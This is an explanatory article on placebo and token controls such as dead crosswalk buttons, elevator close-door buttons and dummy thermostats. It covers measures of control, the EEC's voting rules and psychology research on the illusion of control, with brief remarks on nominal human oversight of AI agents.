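# Placebo and token control: controls that satisfy users without changing outcomes

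## Buttons, thermostats and settings that do nothing

A placebo control, also called an inert control, appears to work but has no effect on the outcome it supposedly governs. The best-known example is the pedestrian button at a crosswalk. At many junctions the lights run on a timer and change at the same moment whether or not anyone presses the button. Other common examples are the close-door button in an elevator and the office thermostat that isn't wired to anything. A token control does work, but only within limits so narrow that it can hardly change what the user cares about. Both kinds can give people a feeling of control, and some designers have installed them for that reason, though many other inert controls came about without that intention.

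### The crosswalk button

The best-documented crosswalk buttons are in New York, and they once worked. Luo (2004) traced their history in the New York Times article *For Exercise in New York Futility, Push Button*. The first probably appeared in 1964, under the traffic commissioner Henry Barnes, and they typically stood where a major road met a minor one. The major road's light stayed green until about 90 seconds after a sensor in the roadway detected a car on the side street or a pedestrian pressed the button. Engineers call this a semi-actuated signal, and it spared drivers on the main road unnecessary red lights.

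Traffic then grew, from about 750,000 cars a day entering Manhattan in 1975 to more than 1.1 million in the holiday season before Luo wrote. Cars on the side streets now tripped the sensors constantly, so pressing the button made little difference. The city was also putting its signals under central computer control so that traffic on a main road would meet one green light after another. This requires each junction to change on schedule, and a pedestrian's press disrupts the timing. Most junctions therefore switched to a fixed cycle, in which the walk signal appears every time, whether or not anyone has pressed the button. By the late 1980s the city had deactivated most of the buttons.

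The city left the buttons on their poles, along with the signs telling people to push them. Removing them would have cost $300 or $400 per intersection, about $1 million in all, and a deputy commissioner told Luo that the city always had a better need for the money. Officials could not remember ever announcing the change.

According to the city's 2004 figures, more than 2,500 of the 3,250 remaining buttons did nothing. The other 750 or so were at intersections where the walk signal comes only when someone presses the button or a car trips the sensor. But a newspaper checked more than 30 intersections in three boroughs and found only one working button. At the city's rate, it should have found about seven, so either the working buttons were mostly in places the newspaper didn't check or the city overcounted them.

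Later official counts are lower. In ABC News' *Why the Crosswalk Buttons in Your City May Not Work* (2014), a city spokeswoman said there were about 100 active buttons and about 1,000 intersections with dead ones. In the latest official count available, which a city spokesperson confirmed to CNN, about 100 of 1,000 buttons worked. The two statements don't quite match, but both suggest that roughly one button in ten works, down from nearly one in four in 2004. Dead buttons have also become rarer because crews remove them when they rebuild an intersection.

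A new button has appeared on New York's corners, and people easily mistake it for the old one. It belongs to an accessible pedestrian signal, a device for blind and low-vision pedestrians. According to NYC DOT's *Accessible Pedestrian Signals*, pressing it during the don't-walk phase brings a spoken "wait" and a slow beep; when the walk phase begins, the button vibrates and the beep speeds up. Lincoln Square BID's *Accessible Pedestrian Signals in Lincoln Square* (2023), from a neighbourhood business group, notes that the button does not make the light change. It is therefore inert for a sighted pedestrian who presses it to hurry the lights, though it works for a blind pedestrian who wants to know when to cross. A federal court has ordered the city to equip at least 10,000 intersections by the end of 2031. The city had reached 3,247 by the end of 2024, according to NYC DOT's *Accessible Pedestrian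 Signals Program Status Report* (2025), and the *Fourth Annual Report* (2026) on the court's order gives a figure of more than 3,961, or 28 percent of all intersections with signals.

New York is not representative of other cities. Crawford's essay *the door close button* (2023) points out that signals in many cities still respond to button presses outside the busiest areas. A pedestrian there who doesn't press may get a shorter walk signal, or none. Traffic engineers in Philadelphia and Bethlehem, Pennsylvania, told WHYY's *Streetsplainer* that their buttons work, or at least should. In London, which has 6,000 traffic signals, Transport for London's director of network management told CNN that pressing the button triggers the pedestrian phase in most cases. At some other crossings the green light comes on automatically, but the agency still asks people to press because that turns on the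 sound and touch signals. Chicago began phasing out its buttons under a policy that put pedestrians ahead of cars, according to WBEZ's *Mixed Signals* (2016).

A crossing button may also work only at certain times. Some signals follow a coordinated timetable at rush hour and respond to the button when traffic is lighter. *Modern life is full of buttons that do absolutely nothing* (Bentley, 2026) describes buttons in parts of the United Kingdom that have an effect only at night. In Brooklyn's Prospect Park, the change depended on whether cars were allowed on the drive. Brownstoner's *Pedestrian Push-Buttons Installed at Park Crossings* reported that pedestrians had to press for a crossing signal whenever the drive was closed to traffic.

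Pedestrians can hardly tell whether a crossing button works, because when they press it and the light then changes, they credit the press. The only way to test the button is to wait without pressing it, and the light might never change. In Popular Science's *3 buttons that don't actually do anything*, the writer prefers to skip this test.

### The close-door button

A popular claim holds that 80 percent of elevator close-door buttons do nothing. Crawford traced the number to a 2014 episode of the radio programme Radiolab, which got it from the curator of an elevator museum. The story spread further after The New York Times published *Pushing That Crosswalk Button May Make You Feel Better, but …* (2016), although that article reported that no figures on working buttons were available.

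What happened to the button in the United States follows from the Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990 and its rules on door timing. Under the current rules, as set out in the U.S. Access Board's *Guide to the ADA Accessibility Standards*, elevator doors must stay fully open for at least 3 seconds after a call. A further minimum, T, runs from the signal that a car has arrived to the moment its doors start to close:

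T = D / 1.5, and never less than 5 seconds

Here D is the distance in feet from a point just in front of the farthest call button to the middle of the elevator door, and 1.5 feet per second is a slow walking pace. If D is 15 feet, the doors have to wait 10 seconds. A passenger cannot shorten either period by pressing the close-door button.

According to Crawford, the door-close button seems dead because of two settings in the elevator's controller. One is the legal minimum time for holding the doors open, and the other is the time they normally stay open. The button works only after the minimum has passed and before the normal time runs out. Installers want quick elevators, so they tend to set the normal time as low as the law allows, and the doors then begin to close by themselves as soon as the button could take effect. Hospitals set a longer time because staff have to wheel beds in. Crawford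 tried the button in two hospitals after the minimum had passed, and the doors shut promptly. They would otherwise have stayed open for close to 20 seconds.

Firefighters also use the door-close button. When a firefighter switches an elevator to fire service, its doors stop closing automatically, so the car cannot leave anyone stranded on a burning floor, and the firefighter closes them with the button. According to Crawford, inspectors test this mode, and an elevator would fail if its button were disconnected. Bentley describes the British version, in which a firefighter can hold the door-open button to look out at a floor and let go to shut the doors at once.

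The timing rules are public, and the elevator industry's trade body confirms that firefighters and maintenance workers can operate the button with a key or code. How often the button works for ordinary passengers is much less certain. The trade body told both the New York Times and CNN that riders cannot make the doors close faster, which would put the gap at zero nearly everywhere. Crawford believes the button works normally once the minimum has passed, based on one manufacturer's manual, technicians' posts and the two hospitals. Popular Science says the button is off in some elevators because the doors close by themselves. None of these sources gives a count of working buttons. A spokesperson for the manufacturer Otis told CNN that outside the United States, whether the button works depends on the building code or the customer.

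### The dummy thermostat

Unlike buttons disabled by a traffic plan or a door-timing rule, dummy thermostats are usually installed on purpose, and several of the people who chose to install them have explained why. The Wall Street Journal brought the practice to public notice in January 2003. According to PLANSPONSOR's summary, *Thermostats Give Office Workers "Cold Shoulder"* (2003), one heating and cooling specialist in Illinois told the paper that as many as 90 percent of office thermostats were dummies, while others put the figure at about 2 percent. Popular Science calls the higher figure almost certainly untrue. The estimates are too far apart to establish the real share.

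The most-cited figure on dummy thermostats comes from *Placebo Stats* (2003), published by the trade paper ACHR News. The paper asked readers on its website whether they had ever installed one, and 51 of the 70 who replied said yes. This is good evidence that the practice exists, but almost none about how common it is. Readers chose whether to answer, and those with an experience to report had more reason to do so. The poll also counted installers rather than thermostats, so a contractor who had fitted one dummy counted as much as one who had fitted hundreds.

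One instructor recalled a shop employee who always complained of the heat. He gave her a thermostat whose air line ended inside a steel beam. She heard it hiss when she turned it and never complained again. Another respondent, Vaughn Langless, had staff who asked for more heat in the morning and less in the afternoon, though the system was keeping the temperature within a degree or two. He mounted a dummy thermostat beside the real one and gave the floor manager the key. The service calls stopped, and as far as he knew the arrangement had stayed in place since 1987. Donald Prather, of a contractors' association, told CNN that as a trainee he was sent to calibrate a thermostat that wasn't connected to anything. His colleagues had kept this from him so that he would be more convincing to the occupant.

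Nearly all of this evidence comes from people who installed the dummies or worked beside those who did, and some of it is less direct. Lockton's *The illusion of control* repeats a story about an office that ended disputes among 30 workers by installing 20 dummy thermostats. Lockton got it from the cartoonist Scott Adams, who got it from a maintenance man. A drop in complaints is also weak evidence of satisfaction, because people stop complaining when they give up. Dan Int-Hout, an engineer, told ACHR News that dummies can sometimes deal with chronic complainers, but that "sooner or later they figure it out." He also warned that complaints may point to a real fault, such as cold air pooling at floor level, which a dummy doesn't fix.

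Some installers used dummy thermostats to protect equipment rather than to placate users. One technician looked after a visiting room where people kept turning the thermostat down to 50 degrees Fahrenheit, which iced up the cooling coil. The building had already lost two compressors. He moved the real control into the duct and left the one on the wall working only as a thermometer, and visitors kept adjusting it.

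Many office thermostats are neither dummies nor fully effective, because they barely change the temperature. 99% Invisible's *User Illusion*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that some office dials adjust the temperature only slightly, and that some buildings add white-noise generators to imitate a fan. REHVA, the European federation of heating and ventilation associations, summarised doctoral research by Atze Boerstra, whose team turned up thermostats in nine modern Dutch office buildings in winter and measured how quickly the rooms warmed. The rate ranged from 0.2 to 2.5 degrees Celsius per hour, depending on the building. In the slowest building, a worker who wanted one more degree would have waited five hours. The summary doesn't suggest that anyone meant these thermostats to deceive. Occupants' impressions of thermostat speed closely tracked the measured speed, so office workers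 may be harder to fool than the installers' stories imply.

Two laboratory studies reached different results on whether control makes people more comfortable when the actual conditions stay the same. Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2014), in *Experimental study of the influence of anticipated control on human thermal sensation*, kept conditions in a climate chamber constant and found that people who expected to have control felt less warm, by 0.4 to 0.5 points on the rating scale, and somewhat more comfortable. Boerstra, te Kulve and colleagues (2015), in *Comfort and performance impact of personal control over thermal environment in summer*, gave 23 people desk fans to adjust in a room at 28°C. In a second session, the researchers controlled the fans, replaying each person's earlier settings. People felt more in control when they set the fans themselves, but no more comfortable. Neither experiment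 tested a dummy thermostat in an office, so the installers' claim remains largely untested.

### Three origins

Inert controls come about in at least three ways, though popular lists of placebo buttons group them together. Some are left over from an older system. New York's crosswalk buttons worked until the city changed its signal system, and they stayed in place for financial reasons. Others work only under certain conditions, such as the close-door button that needs a key or the British crossing button that works at night. A third kind, such as Langless's thermostat, is installed to placate users, and only this kind is a placebo from the start.

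How much deception a dummy control involves depends on why it exists. A technician who installs one to quiet a complaint needs the person who complained to believe it works. New York's traffic signals would run just as well if every pedestrian knew the buttons were dead, so the engineers had no need to deceive anyone. But leaving a disused control in place can become deceptive. By 2004 the city knew that most of its buttons did nothing, yet it kept the signs up, and an official told a reporter there was "no harm" in them. Software controls can arise in all these ways, and those meant to placate users are very easy to build. A feed setting, for example, can merely shuffle posts at random.

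### Forecasts, agents and oversight

People also ask for control over a computer's judgements and actions. An algorithmic forecast is a prediction that a program calculates from data, such as a student's likely test score or a shop's sales next month. Algorithm aversion is reluctance to use an algorithm known to make mistakes, even when it is more accurate than people. One remedy is an adjustment right, which lets people change the algorithm's output, usually within a stated limit that may be as small as two points.

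An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by taking actions, such as running commands, editing files or sending messages, whereas a simple chatbot only answers. Overseeing an agent means supervising it with the ability to notice its errors and to prevent, change or stop what it does. Often, this oversight consists of a person pressing a button marked "approve". If that person hardly affects what the agent does, the oversight is nominal.

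## How to tell inert, token and real control apart

An inert control has no effect on the outcome, a token control has too little effect to matter to the user, and a real control can change the outcome enough to matter to the user. The same control can fall into different categories depending on the outcome and the user. For instance, an elevator's close-door button may be inert for a passenger but real for a firefighter.

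The word "token" has an older use in politics. Arnstein (1969), in *A Ladder of Citizen Participation*, ranked the ways of involving citizens in public decisions on eight rungs. On the middle rungs, which she called tokenism, citizens may speak and even advise, but the powerholders keep the right to decide. Arnstein classifies arrangements by who has the right to decide, whereas the definitions above depend on how much the outcome can change. If officials happen to follow the citizens' advice every time, the advice changes a great deal, but Arnstein would still call the arrangement token.

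### Contingency

The simplest measure compares the chance of an outcome when someone uses the control with its chance when nobody does. Jenkins and Ward (1965), in *Judgment of Contingency Between Responses and Outcomes*, used it in experiments where people pressed one of two buttons and then judged how much control they had over a display. Applied to using or not using a control, their index is:

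ΔP = | P(outcome if used) − P(outcome if not used) |

The measure runs from 0 (no control) to 1 (complete control). It is an absolute value, so a control that prevents an outcome counts as much as one that produces it.

At a crosswalk on a fixed 90-second cycle, the chance of a walk signal within the next two minutes is 1 whether or not a pedestrian presses the button, so ΔP = 1 − 1 = 0. At an on-demand crossing, pressing the button always brings a walk signal within two minutes, but a car on the side street can also trigger one. If a car does so in one two-minute period out of twenty late at night, then ΔP = 1 − 0.05 = 0.95 at that hour.

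Asking users whether a control works is a poor way to find out, because they seldom make this comparison correctly. A pedestrian might press the button at ten crossings and get a prompt walk signal at eight of them, then not press at five others and get a prompt signal at four. Nine of her fifteen experiences fit the belief that the button works: the eight prompt signals after a press and the one delayed signal when she didn't press. But the signal was prompt 80% of the time whether or not she pressed, so ΔP is 0. Jenkins and Ward used the same figures, for eye and hair colour, to show why counting the cases that fit can mislead. In their experiments, people's estimates of control rose with the number of successes over 60 trials and had no relation to the actual contingency.

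The result also depends on the time allowed. In the slowest of the Dutch offices that Boerstra's team measured, turning up the thermostat warmed the room by 0.2 degrees an hour. The contingency is 0 for "one degree warmer within an hour" and close to 1 for "one degree warmer within six hours", if the room would otherwise have stayed at the same temperature. Some definitions of control include speed. According to *Internality and the internalisation of failure*, an environment is controllable to the extent that the available actions lead "adequately quickly, reliably and cheaply" to the outcomes a person wants.

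Contingency can distinguish inert controls from working ones, but it is much less useful for distinguishing token control from real control. For example, a dial that always warms a room by a twentieth of a degree has a contingency of 1 for the outcome "the room gets warmer".

### Channel capacity

A second measure takes the number of different effects into account. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *Empowerment*, proposed it as a general measure of how much influence an animal, person or robot has over what it later perceives. They borrowed the mathematics of communication. The action is the message sent, and what the agent senses afterwards is the message received. If the agent's later perceptions identify exactly which action it took, the action had a distinct effect. If it would have perceived the same thing whatever it did, it had no influence. In symbols:

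empowerment = max I(A; S)

Here A is the action, S is what the agent senses afterwards, and I(A; S) is their mutual information, the average number of bits of information that S provides about A. The maximum is taken over all probability distributions over the available actions. Empowerment therefore measures what a person could do with a control, regardless of how she uses it.

When every action has one certain effect, the formula reduces to the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinguishable effects. A dead button has the same effect whether or not it is pressed, so its capacity is log₂(1), or 0 bits. A working light switch has two effects, so its capacity is 1 bit. A slider with a hundred marked positions but only five distinguishable effects has a capacity of log₂(5), or about 2.3 bits, because positions with the same effect count as one action. Unreliability lowers capacity. If a switch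 does the opposite of what it should one time in ten, at random, its capacity falls from 1 bit to about 0.53.

This measure counts distinguishable outcomes whether or not anyone cares about them. Klyubin and colleagues accepted that an animal living in total darkness has more empowerment if it can produce a flash and see it, whether or not the flash is useful. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) describes a case where this flaw leads an AI assistant to a bad decision. The assistant can give a person one of two interfaces for three steps. One is a board of seven toggles that have no bearing on the four goals she might have. At each step she can flip one toggle or leave the board alone, which gives 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 possible histories, or 9 bits. The other interface lets her reach whichever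 goal she has. She can reach one of four goals at one of three steps, or never reach any, which gives 13 histories, or about 3.7 bits. An assistant that maximised her empowerment would give her the toggle board, and she could not reach any goal. Adding more toggles widens the gap without limit.

Channel capacity also doesn't measure whether people get the effect they intended. A heating switch with its "on" and "off" labels swapped still has a capacity of 1 bit. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues describe an interface that delivers the intended one of two goals 90 percent of the time, and a rewired version that never does. Someone watching the results could learn just as much about the person's goal from either version. The user of the mislabelled switch can change the outcome from the start, but she doesn't have real control until she works out the wiring.

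### The range of value

What neither measure includes is how much the outcomes matter to the user. The obvious repair is to take the best result she can produce with the control and subtract the worst:

range of value = max E(V | a) − min E(V | a)

V is the value of the result to her, a is the action she takes, and E is the expected, or average, value. When there is only one goal, V can be 1 for reaching it and 0 for missing it, and the range becomes the highest achievable chance of success minus the lowest. Solomyak, Emanuel and Eldar (2026) used this version in *The resource elasticity of control* for a treasure-hunting game. A player chooses a train or a plane, only one of which goes to the treasure, and buys up to three tickets to improve the chance of boarding. Players who miss the ride walk, and reach the treasure 20 percent of the time.

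They compared two versions of the game. In the first, a single ticket guarantees boarding. In the second, one ticket is useless, two give a 50 percent chance of boarding and three guarantee it. A player with three tickets can reach the treasure for certain in either version, or miss it for certain by taking the wrong vehicle, so the range is 1 in both. For a player who can afford only one ticket, the range is still 1 in the first version but 0 in the second, because she ends up walking whichever vehicle she picks. Outside games, a right to opt out that takes two hours on the phone may likewise be real for people with a free afternoon and practically inert for everyone else.

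The three measures can give very different results when someone has the right to make only small adjustments. Suppose an algorithm forecasts that a shop will sell 500 coats and orders that number. The manager expects to sell 600, and she may change the order by up to 2 percent, to anything from 490 to 510. The contingency is 1, since the order changes if she uses the right and stays the same if she doesn't. There are 21 possible orders, so the capacity is log₂(21), about 4.4 bits, more than four times that of a light switch. But she can add only 10 of the 100 extra coats she thinks the shop needs, so if she wants to avoid running out, her control is token.

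An equally small right can give real control in another case. If a school admits applicants with a predicted score of at least 70, a teacher who may add two points can get an applicant at 69 admitted, but not one at 50. Token and real control have no natural boundary, because people differ over how large a change has to be before it matters. A researcher classifying a control therefore has to choose a threshold, preferably before seeing the results.

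What people value can also change after they get the control. In an experiment in *Instrumental Divergence and the Value of Control* (Mistry and Liljeholm, 2016), students chose between virtual rooms, each with two slot machines. In some rooms the two machines paid out different coloured tokens, and in others both machines had the same odds. For much of the experiment, the token values made every machine worth the same on average, so the range of value was zero in both kinds of room. When the values shifted, one machine in the varied room was worth $2.30 a play and the other $1.60, a range of 70 cents, while the range in the uniform room stayed at zero. A control that does nothing for a user's present wishes may therefore be worth having for her later ones. A fair assessment should work out the range for preferences she could plausibly develop as well as for those she has today.

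### Luxembourg's vote

Votes are harder to classify, because the effect of one vote depends on the others. A well-known example is the Council of Ministers of the European Economic Community, the forerunner of the European Union. Article 148 of the *Treaty establishing the European Economic Community* gave Germany, France and Italy four votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands two each, and Luxembourg one. When the treaty required a proposal from the European Commission, the Council needed 12 of the 17 votes to adopt it.

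Luxembourg could decide such a vote only if the other five countries cast exactly 11 votes in favour. That could never happen, because each of the others had either two or four votes, and even numbers never add up to 11. Luxembourg's vote was therefore an inert control, although it appeared to carry one-seventeenth of the power.

Voting theorists call a member whose vote can never change the result a null player. The Penrose-Banzhaf index, a standard measure of voting power, is the share of the other members' possible voting patterns in which a given member's vote decides the result. With five other members, there are 2⁵ = 32 patterns. If each of those members is equally likely to vote yes or no, the index equals contingency, which is the chance that a proposal passes if the member votes yes minus the chance that it passes if the member votes no.

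Article 148 contained a separate rule for decisions that needed no Commission proposal. These required 12 votes from at least four members. Germany, France and Italy had 12 votes between them but were only three countries, so if Belgium and the Netherlands voted no, Luxembourg could supply the fourth. That is the only pattern in which it mattered. The treaty also provided for simple majorities and for unanimity, and the counts vary widely:

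| Rule | Patterns (of 32) in which Luxembourg decides | Patterns (of 32) in which Germany decides |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of the six members | 10 | 10 |
| 12 votes, on a Commission proposal | 0 | 10 |
| 12 votes from at least four members | 1 | 9 |
| Unanimity | 1 | 1 |

*Luxembourg in the Early Days of the EEC* (2018) goes further and concludes that Luxembourg was not a null player. Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg cooperated closely. If they settled a common position by two against one and then cast their five votes together, Luxembourg would decide in 6 of the 32 patterns, even under the plain 12-vote rule. A 1966 compromise proposed by Luxembourg's prime minister also gave each country an informal veto where its vital interests were at stake. This is good evidence that Luxembourg had influence, but its own vote remained inert on Commission proposals. The bloc would have given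 it a say over how Belgium and the Netherlands voted.

The index can understate the power of a veto, as the last two rows of the table show. Luxembourg scores 1 in 32 under unanimity, no more than under the four-member rule, although unanimity lets it block anything. The score is low because the index assumes the other five countries vote at random, in which case they would rarely all vote yes. But if ministers bring a proposal to a vote only once the other five support it, Luxembourg's vote decides the outcome every time.

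### Hard cases

A veto that its holder never uses is still real control, provided it would work. The definition concerns what using a control can change, and a person can have good reasons not to use it. Locke's *Essay Concerning Humane Understanding* describes a prisoner whose chains are off and whose doors stand open, but who stays because the night is dark or he has no other lodging. Locke counts him as perfectly free. Contingency compares use with non-use, so when nobody has ever used a veto, the record looks the same whether it works or not. Somebody has to test it to find out, as inspectors test the close-door button in an elevator's fire mode. The same applies to a person overseeing an AI system, whether she must approve each action or holds a switch that stops the system.

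Some settings are said to take effect so slowly that users can't check whether they work. Suppose a social network offers to show a user less politics, phased in over several weeks, while the news itself keeps changing. The setting either affects her feed or it doesn't, so its contingency has a definite value even if she can never discover it. But its empowerment is zero if she can't perceive any effect. Klyubin and colleagues deliberately defined empowerment this way. In their example, a surgeon can see a patient activating a neuron at will, but if the patient never perceives the result, he will never know he has that control. The company could test the setting by turning it on for a random half of a group of users and comparing the feeds. Until someone does this, it is more accurate to call the setting "unverified" than "inert".

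A pedestrian who knows that a crosswalk button is dead isn't deceived by it, but the button is still inert and still appears to work to anyone who doesn't know. If the city put an "out of order" sign on it, the button would stop being a placebo control because it would no longer appear to work.

In the chapter *Of Power*, John Locke imagines a man who is carried into a room while asleep and locked in with someone he longs to see. He wakes, is delighted with the company and stays willingly, never finding out that he couldn't have left. Locke says the man stays voluntarily but is not at liberty, because liberty is the power to do a thing or not do it, according to one's own preference.

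The contingency matches Locke's conclusion. The man will be in the room whether or not he tries the door, so his control over leaving is zero. The range of value matches it too, but only because it compares the best result with the worst. If he values staying at 10 and leaving at 0, the range is 10 with a working door and 0 with a locked one. A measure of how much he could gain by using the door would be 0 in both cases, so it would miss the effect of the lock. But the range also counts the power to make things worse. By this measure, a button that deletes all of a user's files gives her a great deal of control, even if she never wants it.

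Philosophers still disagree about what the man lacks, and *The instability of freedom as noninterference* sets out three positions. Thomas Hobbes held that a choice is free if the option the person prefers is open, which would make Locke's man free. Isaiah Berlin required every option to be open, because otherwise a prisoner could free himself by learning to like his cell. Philip Pettit extends this argument to doors that are open only because a doorkeeper is feeling generous. If the doorkeeper's goodwill were enough, a person could become free by flattering him, which Pettit considers absurd. In his view, freedom requires that nobody have the power to shut the door.

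Berlin's requirement fits the definitions of control best, since a control should work whichever option the user chooses. Pettit's is stricter. Many controls that count as real while they last would fail it, because someone else can take them away. A company that offers a working privacy setting can usually remove it in the next update, and officials who take advice, as on the middle rungs of Arnstein's ladder, can stop taking it at any time.

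### Changing the output and changing who uses the system

Whether a control is inert, token or real depends on how it affects the outcome it supposedly governs, but it can also have large effects on other things. Vaughn Langless's dummy thermostat had no effect on the temperature, but the service calls stopped. Similarly, letting people adjust an algorithm's forecast, even by no more than two percentiles, can change how many of them use the algorithm while changing the forecast very little.

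A hypothetical example shows why the two effects need separate measurement. Suppose people's own forecasts miss by 15 points on average and an algorithm's miss by 10. Of 100 people, 40 use the algorithm when they must accept its forecasts unchanged, and 70 use it when they may adjust them by up to two points. If the adjustments neither help nor hurt on average, the average error across all 100 people falls from 13 points to 11.5. The whole improvement comes from the 30 additional people who use the algorithm. An adjustment can still reduce the error of any one forecast by at most two points.

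Different people also control the two effects. The user can choose to move the forecast by two points, while the designer decides whether to offer that adjustment. Offering it raises the share of people using the algorithm from 0.4 to 0.7, a contingency of 0.3. The same feature can therefore give the user token control over the forecast and the designer real control over whether people use the algorithm.

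## Why people value control that changes nothing

People who like a control that hardly affects the result must be getting something else from it. Psychologists began studying what that is around 1970, using electric shocks, loud noise and lottery tickets. They reported that people under stress are calmer when they believe they have control, a finding with fair support. They also reported that choosing makes people expect better luck, but that finding has failed most recent tests. Researchers who study fairness have found that people appreciate a say in a decision even when it comes too late to count, so a control that does nothing can sometimes please users who know it does nothing.

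### Shocks, noise and a button nobody pressed

Geer, Davison and Gatchel (1970) gave 40 people six-second electric shocks and asked them to react when each one began. After ten shocks, the researchers told half of them that faster reactions would make the shocks shorter. The other half heard only that the shocks would get shorter. Everyone then received three-second shocks however quickly they reacted, so nobody had any control. The people who thought they had control still showed fewer spontaneous skin conductance responses (brief increases in sweating that indicate arousal) and a smaller response at the start of each shock.

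Both groups felt shocks of the same length and expected them to get shorter, so the difference probably came from whether participants believed they had shortened the shocks themselves. This false belief was easy to hold because the experimenters promised shorter shocks for quick reactions, and the shocks then got shorter. People who press a disconnected crosswalk button get similar false evidence that it works whenever the light changes. However, skin conductance measures arousal rather than satisfaction, and a person can be calmer without being more satisfied.

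David Glass and Jerome Singer got a similar result with a control that nobody used. In *Psychic Cost of Adaptation to an Environmental Stressor* (1969), written with Lucy Friedman, they had people work on simple tasks during unpredictable bursts of 108-decibel noise. The experimenter told some of them that a button would stop the noise, but that he would rather they didn't press it. They didn't, so they heard as much noise as the others. Afterwards everyone tried some puzzles, a few of them secretly impossible, and proofread a text. Those who'd had the button persisted longer with the impossible puzzles and missed fewer errors in the text.

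Since nobody pressed the button, the results would have been the same whether it worked or not. The experiment therefore gives a designer no special reason to install a fake. A real stop button that people rarely need should bring the same relief, and it will work when somebody does press it.

Other research on noise mostly supports the same conclusion, though it has gaps. In *Controllable and uncontrollable stress in humans*, 10 volunteers listened to 100-decibel noise on two days, with control over it on only one. Without control, they felt more helpless, tense and depressed, and had more of a stress hormone in their blood. But their control was real, so the experiment can't show the effect of only believing one has control. *Human response to environmental noise* reports a survey of 1,015 people about aircraft noise. People who felt more in control suffered less from some effects of the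 noise but not others. Where feeling in control made a difference, it predicted the effects better than the noise level did. The survey can't show which came first, because people who suffer badly from noise may conclude that they have no control over it.

In *Making Your World More Livable*, a bulletin for families, Singer and Glass remark that some citizens form committees against rising noise while others happily go to concerts and dances that exceed every legal safety standard. Being able to leave whenever they like may help the concertgoers tolerate the noise, though presumably they also enjoy the music.

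The closest experiment to a true placebo control involved patients with panic disorder, who can become extremely anxious when they breathe air with extra carbon dioxide. The experimenters gave patients a dial and told them it could lower the carbon dioxide. The dial had no effect on the gas, but having it reduced the patients' anxiety and panic symptoms (reviewed in Clark and Wohl, 2021, *Langer's Illusion of Control and the Cognitive Model of Disordered Gambling*).

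*Controllability and human stress* (1979) proposes an explanation called the minimax hypothesis. A person who controls an unpleasant event attributes her relief to her own response, which she will still have next time, so she can count on minimizing the worst future danger. Without control, her relief depends on something that might change, so she can't count on this. The hypothesis fits the unused button well, since someone who believes she can stop the noise may not mind hearing it now if she doesn't expect to have to put up with anything unbearable later.

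The hypothesis also suggests that the relief would end if the noise became unbearable and she pressed a dead button, because she would lose the guarantee when she most needed it.

### The chosen lottery ticket

The phrase "illusion of control", meaning the belief that one influences an outcome more than one does, comes from the title of a 1975 paper by the psychologist Ellen Langer. Clark and Wohl recount her best-known experiment, in which office workers bought $1 lottery tickets, each a card with a picture of a football player. Twenty-seven people picked their own card. The experimenter gave another 26 people cards that matched the ones the first group had picked. Just before the draw, the experimenter offered to buy the tickets back. People who had picked their own asked for $8.67 on average, and the others asked for $1.96, although every ticket had the same chance of winning.

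Another of Langer's experiments varied how involved people were, without letting anyone choose their numbers. Some participants learned their ticket's three numbers over successive days, and others learned all three at once. Langer then offered to exchange the ticket for one in a lottery with obviously better odds. Among those who had learned their numbers gradually, 64 percent kept the original ticket, compared with 32 percent of the others. If an illusion of control was responsible, it led people to turn down a better chance of winning.

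Langer inferred from the prices people asked for their lottery tickets that choosing a ticket makes people feel more likely to win. But asking prices depend on more than the odds. Klusowski, Small and Simmons (2021), in *Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control?*, point out that a person may want to keep a ticket because it shows her favourite player. She may also dread selling the ticket she picked and then watching it win. Either reason could raise her asking price without any false belief about her chances.

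The effect was also hard to replicate. *the illusion of the illusion of control* (2015), a post on a statistics blog, drew attention to a 1995 article by Kühberger and colleagues, who had tried four times and failed each time. They could find no earlier replication of Langer's lottery-ticket experiment in social psychology or decision theory. According to Clark and Wohl, a team in Quebec led by Robert Ladouceur also struggled to reproduce her results with coin tosses and dice. Some studies did find the effect, including *The deployment of personal luck* (2002), in which people who had a choice in a game of chance thought they were luckier and more likely to win.

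### Seventeen more experiments

Klusowski and colleagues expected to find that choosing has a robust effect on how likely people feel to win. They ran 17 experiments with 10,825 participants and registered their plans in advance. In the first experiment, some people chose three of the numbers from one to six and others got three at random. Anyone who held the winning number received 20 cents. The choosers rated their likelihood of winning at 5.49 on average on a nine-point scale, and the others rated theirs at 5.45. Whether the choosers picked their numbers before or after the computer drew the winning number made no difference.

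Six more lotteries, including some with real bets, a roulette wheel or unknown odds, gave the same result. In the ninth experiment, people ate one of four chocolates that looked identical. Those who picked their own didn't expect to enjoy it more than those who got one at random, and they didn't enjoy it more either.

A crude measure can miss a real effect, so Klusowski and colleagues also checked whether theirs responded to choices that really helped. When all six numbers in a lottery had a 35 percent chance of winning, people bet 18 of their 50 cents whether or not they could choose their number. When the chances ranged from 10 to 60 percent, people who could choose bet 25 cents and the others bet 20. The results were similar with pictures of chocolates. When labels gave the flavours, people who could choose expected a satisfaction of 7.84 out of 9, compared with 6.04 for people who couldn't.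 Without labels, the figures were 6.37 and 6.19, too close to count as a difference.

A small effect did appear when the researchers asked people for probabilities. A computer put a $1 bonus in one of several identical boxes. With three boxes, people who had chosen their box gave it a 35.6 percent chance on average, compared with 32.1 percent among people who were randomly assigned one. Choice can produce such a gap without changing anyone's beliefs about the boxes, so this may not be Langer's illusion, though it resembles it.

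Suppose that 80 people in every 100 think the three boxes are equally likely to win. The other 20 each have a hunch about one box, and give it 50 percent and the other two 25 percent each. If everybody chooses, those 20 take their favourites, and the average estimate for one's own box is:

0.8 × 33.3 + 0.2 × 50 = 36.7 percent

If the computer assigns the boxes, the 20 people with favourites get them only a third of the time. Their average estimate for their own box is (50 + 25 + 25) / 3, or 33.3 percent, the same as everyone else's. The choosers therefore seem over three points more confident, even though choosing did not change their beliefs.

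The last two experiments tested this explanation by asking some participants for their estimates before they had a box. A third of them in one experiment and about a quarter in the other already thought the boxes differed, although the instructions stated that the chances were equal. Choosing didn't strengthen these hunches. In the final experiment, people gave the box they favoured most a 38.0 percent chance before any selection, 37.3 percent after choosing and 40.6 percent after random assignment.

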